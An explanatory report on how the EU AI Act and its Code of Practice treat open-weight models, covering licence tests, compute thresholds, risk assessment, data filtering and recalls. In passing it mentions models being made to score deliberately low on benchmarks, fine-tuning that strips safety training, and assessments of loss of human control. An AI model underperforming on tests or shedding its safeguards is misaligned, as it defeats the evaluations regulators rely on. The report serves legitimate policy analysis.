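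Suppose the volunteers' licence forbids using their model to rank job applicants. The Act lists hiring as high-risk because of the danger to people's rights, which supports the ban. But the Act permits such tools if their providers meet its requirements, so an official could find the licence's blanket ban disproportionate. The volunteers would do better to publish the model under a standard open-source licence and include non-binding advice against using it for hiring in the documentation.

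Developers who forbid dangerous uses risk having to write documentation that those who permit every use can skip, which is an odd incentive in a law about safety. Such a ban might influence companies that take legal advice, though fraudsters would ignore it.

### How four kinds of licence fare

| Licence | Main restriction | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 or MIT | Users must keep the copyright and licence notices | Yes |
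| Meta's Llama licence | The largest companies need separate permission | No |
| Research-only licence | No commercial use | No |
| Licence with safety restrictions, such as OpenRAIL-M | A list of forbidden uses | Uncertain |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that many AI developers also use for model weights. Both let people use, change, sell and redistribute the work for any purpose. They satisfy the licence test on any reading of the guidelines, but the provider still has to publish the required information and avoid monetising the model.

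Meta's licence for its Llama models lets users download and adapt them free of charge and allows most commercial use. However, a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must request a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. This limit affects only a few companies, but it disqualifies the licence from the open-source exemption because paragraph 83 of the guidelines lists "usage restrictions triggered by user scale thresholds" among examples of unacceptable terms. Meta must therefore provide the full documentation for Llama models that are subject to the Act.

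Research-only licences fail for a similar reason. Paragraph 83 of the guidelines lists a limit to non-commercial or research use as its first example of a disqualifying restriction. Mistral has published some of its models under such a licence and sold commercial licences for them, an arrangement that would also fail the guidelines' monetisation test.

OpenRAIL-M licences, such as the one for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, are hard to classify. They permit commercial use and redistribution but ban certain uses, and anyone who passes on the model must pass on the bans. The Stable Diffusion licence's ban on exploiting or harming children would easily satisfy paragraph 84. Its ban on using the model to give medical advice is harder to defend as proportionate, because it covers a hospital's carefully tested tool as well as a fraudster's website. The Commission has not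 explained whether a single excessive ban would disqualify the whole licence, but its insistence that none of the four rights may be missing suggests that it would.

### The Open Source Initiative asks for more

In October 2024, two months after the AI Act entered into force, the Open Source Initiative published its own definition of open-source AI. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Developers must also provide what a skilled person would need to make substantial changes, including information about the training data.

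| Subject | AI Act exemption for models | Open Source Initiative's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Must be public | Must be public |
| Training code | Not required | Complete code required |
| Training data | Not a condition, though every provider owes a public summary | Enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |
| Limits on use | Perhaps, if they are proportionate safety terms | None |
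| Charging for the model | Ends the exemption | Allowed |

The definition does not require developers to publish the data itself, which they may be unable to do if, for example, it contains medical records or copyrighted works. But they must describe all of it, including how they obtained and filtered it, and list the public or purchasable datasets so that others can get them.

When the Initiative tested its definition on existing models, EleutherAI's Pythia passed and Mistral's Mixtral did not. Mixtral has an Apache 2.0 licence, so it meets the AI Act's licence test, but Mistral did not disclose the training data in the detail the Initiative wanted. Some Llama models fail both the Initiative's definition and the AI Act's.

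The two definitions differ partly because they have different purposes. The Initiative wanted to preserve for AI what open source gives programmers, the ability to understand a work and rebuild it. Legislators had to decide who could safely skip two sets of documents. They handled training data separately, by requiring every provider to publish a summary of it. But the summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights, and a researcher could not recreate a model from it.

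### Does the exemption reward false claims of openness?

Critics say the AI Act encourages "openwashing", or presenting something as open when it is open in name only. The Open Source Initiative had earlier made the same criticism of the CRA. *Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the AI Act's definition minimalist because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to replicate the model. The paper argues that companies can publish supposedly open models with restrictive clauses, and gives Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct as examples.

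The guidelines largely address this criticism as it applies to licences. The Commission's examples exclude research-only releases and Llama, the best-known model that people call open source despite a restrictive licence. Mistral 7B-Instruct is a poor example of a restrictive licence, because Mistral released it under Apache 2.0.

The complaint about data is stronger, because a company can release weights under Apache 2.0, publish only the required summary of the training data, and receive the same exemption as a research group that documents every dataset and shares its training code. If the Act's use of "open source" becomes the accepted meaning of the term, companies will have less reason to document their datasets fully or share their training code.

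The exemption spares such companies some paperwork, part of which they have to publish anyway, and leaves their copyright duties in place. For a large company with a legal department, that is a weak reason to choose one licence over another, and a reputation for being "open" probably matters more. The lack of checking may be a bigger problem. A provider decides for itself whether it qualifies and does not have to apply to anyone, so a mistaken or false claim may come to light only when the AI Office asks for documents the provider never prepared.

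### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not amend Articles 2(12), 53(2) or 54(6) of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows their text unchanged.

The guidelines are probably unchanged, but this is less certain. Mayer Brown dates them 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, which could mean there is a new version. The dates are probably mistakes, though, because the criteria it describes match those of 2025, and the Commission issued the original guidelines on 18 July of that year. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines regularly.

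The amending law does affect open-source developers through other articles. It adds to Article 5 a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers open-source image generators because Article 2(12) does not exempt prohibited systems. A provider breaks it by marketing a system for that purpose, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it "without requiring significant technical modification".

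The provider of a downloadable image generator cannot filter requests on other people's computers, so it has to act before release, for example by removing sexual images from the training data or training the model to refuse. Recital 12 of the amending law makes some allowance for this. If people get around the safeguards, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, for example as open source.

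A change to Article 25(4) could cause more trouble for the volunteers whose language model is used in a recruitment company's tool for ranking applicants. Under the amended paragraph, the company must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI model for its high-risk system. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of openly licensed tools and components are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. The amending law also made breaches of the paragraph punishable by fines.

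Article 53(2) excuses the volunteers from preparing information for companies that use their model, but Article 25(4) appears to require them to agree on much the same information with each company that uses it for a high-risk purpose. They may not know that the recruitment company exists. Article 25(4) applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027. Before then, the Commission could confirm in its required guidelines on Article 25 that a standard licence and a published description of the model are enough.

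## Where does the systemic-risk line fall, and which open models cross it?

An openly licensed general-purpose model loses its exemption if it is classed as having systemic risk, which depends mostly on how much computation was used to train it. Article 51(2) of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training). That is a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for calling a model general-purpose. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is well above the 10^25 threshold, though several open models that have since surpassed Llama in ability appear to be below it.

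### Two routes into the class

A general-purpose model poses systemic risk under Article 51(1) if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent to a model that does. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The legislators chose 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models. The European Commission puts the cost of training a model of that size at tens of millions of euros and notes that only a handful of companies had built one. Compute is also a more practical measure than capability because developers have to reserve computers in advance, so they can estimate the total before training begins. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the line. The notification includes the estimate, to two significant figures, and the method behind it.

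The provider can contest the classification in the same notification by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It might submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission considers the case. According to the European Commission, a provider cannot avoid classification by citing its safeguards, because a model with safeguards still has risks that someone must keep assessing.

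The Commission also treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, which could help Meta. Llama 3.1 405B was on the market before August 2025, so Meta has until August 2027 to comply. By then, Meta could argue that the three-year-old model is far behind the most advanced models. If the Commission agreed, the model would no longer be classified as having systemic risk, even though its training compute had not changed.

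For designation, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy use;
- the types of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences;
- benchmark results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
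- the number of registered end users.

No number of parameters triggers the presumption of systemic risk, although some reports describe the line as a parameter count. The confusion may come from Annex XIII, since summaries such as the one by the law firm Paul, Weiss list parameters first among the designation criteria.

The two criteria on users suit closed models better than open ones. A developer can count the accounts of people who use a model through its servers, but people who download the weights and run them on their own machines usually don't register with anyone. An open model could therefore be in use across Europe with few registered users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study prepared for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach. It covers harms that grow with use, such as a bias that does little damage in one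 product but a lot in thousands.

### What counts towards the total

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so a developer cannot stay under it by splitting the work into stages. Under the Commission's guidelines, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities counts, with some exceptions.

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Evaluations and safety testing |
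| Later fine-tuning | Experiments that only taught the researchers something |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| The original training of any weights that the developer merges or builds on | Training a "teacher" model whose knowledge the developer distils into the new one |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |

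Generating synthetic data, which is text or other material that a model produces for training, can use up much of the 10^25 FLOP allowance. Generating a token, a short piece of text, takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to write 1 trillion tokens. If the developer keeps only the best tenth and so has to generate 10 trillion tokens, the figure rises to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or four-fifths of the allowance, before the new model starts training.

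### How to estimate a model's compute

For a typical language model, the estimate needs only two figures:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running the text through the model takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and then working backwards to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

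The European Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Most large open models now use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. For those, N is the number of active parameters per token.

Llama 3.1 405B is dense. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

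DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama, but training it took less than a tenth of the compute, so it is well below the line. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place it above Llama.

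Providers may instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. This works for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI published the training time (2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips) but not the number of tokens. Under the Commission's assumptions about the speed and use of these chips, the result is about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been only 7.5 × 10^24.

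### The open models against the line

The table applies these methods to developers' published figures for open-weight models released up to April 2026. Some of these models' licences would not pass the Act's open-source test.

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Over 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 340 billion | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
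| Meta Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 5.1 billion | Not published | 3.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 41 billion | Not published | Unknown | Only if trained on more than 41 trillion tokens |
| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | About 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 | No |
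| Zhipu GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 17 billion | Not published | Unknown | Only if trained on more than 98 trillion tokens |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | More than 32 trillion | At least 9.4 × 10^24 | Too close to call |

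Only the two dense models from 2024 clearly cross the line. Developers of later models spread the parameters across many experts, which let them build much larger models without a matching rise in compute.

The token-based estimates are probably too low, because they leave out reinforcement learning (further training in which the model is rewarded for good answers) and private synthetic data. Most of the models are too far from the systemic-risk threshold for this to matter much, but the omitted compute could put DeepSeek-V4-Pro over it, since that model is only 6 × 10^23 FLOP short. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 percent margin of error, so DeepSeek might be able to defend an estimate on either side of the threshold.

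Open models released later in 2026 may well have crossed the threshold. A model with as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reach it with 34 trillion training tokens. In April, the regulatory news service MLex reported that tens of models, open and closed, were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

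Outsiders can make these estimates only when developers publish the inputs, and the Act does little to make open developers publish them. Open developers whose models fall below the systemic-risk line are exempt from the documentation that would record the figure. The Commission would have to request it, and may have no reason to do so until it suspects that a provider has wrongly placed its model below the line.

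### When does somebody who modifies a model become its provider?

The guidelines' threshold, a third of the original training compute, is very high for a large model. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train the whole model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A company that trained the model on 10 billion tokens of legal text would use about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the original compute.

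If a company did pass the threshold, its version would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities because the original had them. The company would then have to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties itself. The Commission reasons that Meta could not reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining would change the model's risks. It concedes that few modifications are this large today.

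The rule uses a fraction because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is, because fine-tuning that removes a model's safety training can use very little.

If a company adapting a model cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train the original, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For a model with 41 billion active parameters, such as Mistral Large 3, the lower figure is equivalent to training on about 135 billion tokens. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore leave those who adapt its model with duties they would otherwise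 have avoided.

The guidelines also seem to leave a gap just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If a company adds 1 × 10^24 FLOP of training to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used roughly 9.4 × 10^24, the new version's total is above 10^25, because the compute behind reused weights counts. But the company has added only about a ninth of the original compute, less than the one-third that would make it the provider of the new version, and DeepSeek's own version is still below the threshold. The same could happen with any original above 7.5 × 10^24. The Commission could close the gap by relying on the test behind the one-third figure, which is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

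### Efficient and distilled models

The main objection to the threshold is that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) called the AI Act's compute thresholds "unidimensional" and a significant shift from the law's original, technologically neutral design. The European Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable one at present.

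Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. GLM-5 is far more capable than Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a fifth of the compute to train. If the threshold is meant to identify models with dangerous abilities, it now gets these two wrong, because Llama 3.1 405B is above it and GLM-5 is below.

Distillation widens the gap between a model's training compute and its abilities. A developer trains a small student model to imitate the outputs of a large teacher, and the student gains abilities that would have taken much more compute to develop from scratch. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters generated 1 trillion of those tokens privately, that adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 4.4 × 10^24. This total excludes the compute used to train the teacher, even if that was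 10^26 FLOP.

One practical reason to leave out the teacher model's training compute is that developers often distil from another company's model and cannot know how much compute went into it. The exclusion does not apply when a developer cuts down a large model and retrains what is left, because the developer is reusing the large model's weights and has to count the compute that produced them.

The European Commission describes designation as a way to cover models that fall below the threshold but may still pose systemic risks. The Commission could legally designate GLM-5 or a distilled student model, because both are general-purpose models and Annex XIII allows it to consider benchmark results.

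Designation is slow in practice because the Commission has to notice a model, assess it and issue a decision, whereas the presumption applies automatically and before training. The provider's systemic-risk duties begin when it learns of the decision. By then, thousands of people may have copied the weights of an open-weight model.

A benchmark test could make the process faster. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, includes a proposal to combine scores from several general tests into one weighted measure. The Commission would choose a reference model, and any model that scored above it would be classed as having high-impact capabilities. The proposal calls for an update every six months, which would be necessary because leading models have since come close to perfect scores on some of the suggested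 tests, such as the programming test HumanEval. Developers can also train a model for a known test or make it deliberately score low, but they cannot easily change how much compute they used.

### A biology model outside the definition

Designation works less well for specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that designs proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, ESM3 fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the developer's servers, which filter requests for safety.

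Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They thought its provider should have to assess and reduce that risk, but concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate the model.

Article 51 lets the Commission designate only general-purpose models as having systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a general-purpose model can generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give a model of "physical systems" as an example of one that is too narrow to qualify. To designate ESM3, the Commission would first have to decide that designing proteins in many different ways makes a model general-purpose.

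ESM3 could arguably count as a general-purpose model. The Act does not define "significant generality", and recital 98 associates it with models of at least a billion parameters. Recital 110 lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. The guidelines allow for exceptional cases and do not bind the courts. But the legislators may have been thinking of a language model that can also read genetic sequences, in which case the reference in Annex XIII does not support counting ESM3.

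The downloadable ESM3 is a weak example of the problem because it fails the language part of the general-purpose rule and probably the compute part too. It has 1.4 billion parameters, and one pass through the 771 billion training tokens that Qureshi and colleagues report would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Its developer would have had to run through the data at least 15 times to reach the rule's figure of 10^23. Qureshi and colleagues also write that the developer trained it with 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but that figure appears to belong to the 98-billion-parameter version, which nobody can download.

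The evidence of danger is also limited. The judgement about the four steps is the researchers' own, and according to other work they cite, current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Their legal point would matter more for a larger open model trained on dangerous viruses, which could stay outside the systemic-risk rules however capable it became.

### Has the Commission designated a model or moved the line?

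Since 2 August 2025, the Commission has been able to designate models on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, but it did not appoint the panel until June 2026. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that, at the meeting on 23 November 2026, the AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions. It also reports that the panel had helped draft questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. It mentions no alert or designation. The panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on cyber, biological and other risks.

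A classification dispute might also never become public. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

Pressure to change the threshold began before the duties applied. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the threshold itself through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, and planned to brief the member states that September.

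The Commission had made no commitment on the compute threshold by April 2026. A February LexisNexis headline, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had put aside the criteria for designating models, among other items. Mayer Brown's summary of the July 2026 amendments to the Act does not mention a new threshold, so 10^25 appears to stand.

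The two main criticisms of the threshold would move it in opposite directions. If the class is meant for the few most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers spend more on training. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B, the only models in the table that are clearly over the present line. If the class is instead meant for models that can do serious harm, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, which would bring several of the 2026 open models under the full rules. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours a higher threshold, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. But the rules would then rely more on designation, for which the Commission has yet to set detailed criteria.

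## Can a developer meet systemic-risk duties once the weights are public?

Article 55 of the AI Act adds to the ordinary duties of providers whose models pose systemic risk. These providers must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The developer of an open-weight model can do most of this work before release but much less afterwards.

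In its guidelines, the European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the main training run through its "development, market availability, and use", and expects the provider to keep assessing and mitigating risks throughout. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what people ask it, close their accounts, change the model or switch it off, but it can't do any of this with copies that others run from published weights.

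| Duty | Before release | Still possible afterwards | No longer possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model, including versions without safeguards | Repeat the tests with newer methods | Correct the copies after a bad result |
| Risk mitigation | Filter training data, delay the release | Publish warnings, tools and safer versions | Screen requests, block users, force an update |
| Incident reporting | Set up channels for reports | Follow the news and report what comes to light | See how people use private copies |
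| Cybersecurity | Protect the weights from theft | Protect versions that remain unpublished | Keep the published weights secret |

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* explains in detail how a provider can comply. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. They apply to both open and closed models, with a few special rules for downloadable weights.

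### Testing the model without its safeguards

A company that signs the Code must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market. The assessment must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent experts must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than a model already accepted as safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

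Under the Code, evaluators need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people who might misuse it. Developers of closed models normally keep that version inside the company, but outsiders can make one from an open model. A developer should therefore base its decision to publish the weights on how that version performs.

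OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, although that model appears to be well below the systemic-risk threshold. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers trained the model to do as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tasks. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the model. The company had an interest in a reassuring answer, and the test covered only techniques that its researchers knew about. Still, this kind of test is more informative about an open model than checking how often the finished version refuses dangerous requests.

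After release, any researcher or official can download the model and test it without asking for access. The developer must update its report to the AI Office if new tools, the use of more computing power or an incident undermines its original reasoning.

The developer probably also has to plan for most of the changes others make to the model. The Commission makes modifiers responsible only for very large changes, which the original developer could not foresee. This implies that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including those that remove the model's safeguards.

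### Safeguards that survive release

The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including attempts to retrain the model, and to suit how the developer distributes the model. Anyone who has the weights can remove safeguards added after training, and the developer cannot filter requests to private copies. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on what it does during training.

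The Code lists filtering training data as one of eight example safeguards, and illustrates it with data that might teach a model undesirable behaviour, such as misreporting its own reasoning. For open weights, filtering is more promising as a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The main experiment on this appeared a month after the Code.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues, including researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a smaller model to select which of those to remove.

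The filtered models did much worse on tests about biological threats but no worse on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. Filtering withstood this more than ten times as well as methods applied after training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example through a search tool.

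These models were small. Training one on about 550 billion tokens takes roughly 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the systemic-risk threshold. Larger models can learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses, so the result might not hold for them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, found some evidence that it would. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. For the largest models they trained, it reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000 would have.

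Another approach deals with documents that a filter mislabels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) directed what a model learned from flagged documents into a separate set of parameters, which they then deleted. They tested this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after an earlier method that makes a finished model "unlearn" a subject.

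Together these experiments suggest that a developer can make an open model lastingly less useful for some attacks if it decides to do so before training. The approach seems best suited to specialised knowledge, such as biology. It is harder to apply to cyberattacks because a model that is good at finding and repairing software flaws has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

Filtering training data also comes too late for models that have already been trained, such as Llama 3.1 405B. Meta can still evaluate, document and monitor that model and publish a safer version, but users can keep running the original.

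### Deciding whether to publish

A signatory may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it wrote itself. For the four main risks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability. The signatory must also leave a safety margin in case its safeguards fail or somebody disables them.

The Code lists a model's "release and distribution strategies" among the sources of risk, along with how easily people can remove its safeguards. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore need a wider safety margin than one that keeps them private. However, the Code does not treat open release as unacceptable in itself.

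The Code suggests that a developer first offer the model through its own servers and hold back the weights. The developer can then learn how people use and misuse the model before deciding whether to publish the weights. This delays any open release but gives the developer information it could not get after releasing the weights immediately.

A developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval, but it must send the office its safety report by the time it places the model on the market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. If officials find a serious gap in the report on a closed model, they can still ask for changes that reach every user. But copies of an open model's weights can spread beyond the developer's control within those three weeks.

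A developer can skip the independent evaluation, the six-monthly updates and the public summary of its safety report if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have come onto the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about it to judge its risks. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must not differ in any way likely to increase the risk materially.

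A developer could compare a new open model with an older open one in this way. A closed model would be a poor reference for an open release, because publishing the weights can itself increase the risk. A model also cannot serve as a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe that its own risks are unacceptable, so the rule gives no general permission to publish a model because an equally dangerous one is already available.

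### Finding out about misuse

The Code lists monitoring methods that work without access to users' conversations. A developer can collect feedback, pay people who find flaws, support outside research, and search code repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of its model. Signatories must also look at police and media reports, and tell the companies that build on their models how to report incidents.

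The deadline for an initial report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

Suppose criminals use an altered copy of an open model to break into a hospital's network. The hospital notices the intrusion but cannot tell which model the criminals used. Months later, the police find the copy on a seized computer and tell the developer. The deadline starts only then, because it runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

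The developer must then report the dates, the harm and the chain of events, as far as it knows them. It must also analyse the cause, including the criminals' prompts and the model's outputs. Records of these may exist only on the seized computer, or not at all. The Code lets the developer note that information is missing, so it can comply fully while giving the AI Office very little information.

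It is also unclear when monitoring may stop. Under the Code, it lasts until the model's "retirement" from the market. A developer might remove the model's download page and claim to have retired it while thousands of copies remained in use. The Commission's definition of the lifecycle includes use, which suggests that removing the page would not end the duty to monitor.

### When security duties end

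Before release, a signatory must protect the weights against theft by insiders and outside groups. The Code's benchmark for an outside group is a team comparable to ten experienced professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The required measures include encryption, a register of every copy and background checks on staff. They matter even if the developer plans to publish the weights, since a thief could release them before the developer has finished its tests or after it has decided against publication.

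The security commitment ends once anyone can download the weights. This is sensible, since the weights are no longer secret. It also fits recital 115 of the AI Act, which calls for cybersecurity protection throughout the model's lifecycle only "if appropriate".

Under a separate exemption, a signatory does not have to follow the security commitment for a model whose weights are still secret if a more capable model is already available for download. One company's open release can therefore end another company's security duties under the Code for a less capable model. The assumption is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing a model when a better one is free.

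That assumption could fail if the secret model is weaker overall but better at something dangerous, such as virology. The Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. Its glossary also defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so on a literal reading, a downloadable model below the threshold, such as GLM-5, would not count in the comparison however capable it was. The AI Office could avoid that result because the Code calls for interpreting its terms in light of their purpose.

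### What a recall could achieve

The European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", according to its *Article 93* page. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. Such a request is in practice an order, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply.

The AI Act defines "recall" only for AI systems, as a measure "aiming to achieve" their return to the provider, their removal from service or their disabling. If the same meaning applies to models, a developer could comply by making a serious attempt at recall, even if copies survived. It could delete the files from its own pages, ask other hosts to do the same and urge known users to stop using the model.

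A developer may have no legal means of forcing people who already have the weights to stop using them. The Apache 2.0 licence, for instance, grants copyright permission irrevocably. The Code suggests restricting a model by changing its licence, but the new licence would bind only people who obtain the model under it.

A recall would therefore have most effect on law-abiding businesses and least on criminals. It could still help if the danger came from ordinary use, for example if thousands of companies had built a seriously biased model into their products. It would do little about a model that helps people make weapons, because they would need only one surviving copy.

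Some customers choose open-weight models because nobody can take away a copy they have downloaded. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that European companies became more interested in Chinese open models after US export controls briefly took an Anthropic model offline in June 2026. If customers download a model to guard against such a decision, a European recall can't remove their copies either.

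### Which open-weight developers have signed?

In August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter.

At least 13 of these 22 companies have published the weights of general-purpose or image models. They are Google (Gemma), Microsoft (Phi), IBM (Granite), OpenAI (gpt-oss), Mistral, Cohere (Command), Aleph Alpha (Pharia), Black Forest Labs (FLUX), ServiceNow (Apriel), Almawave (Velvet), LINAGORA (Lucie), Pleias and xAI (Grok). Mistral released another downloadable model in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026).

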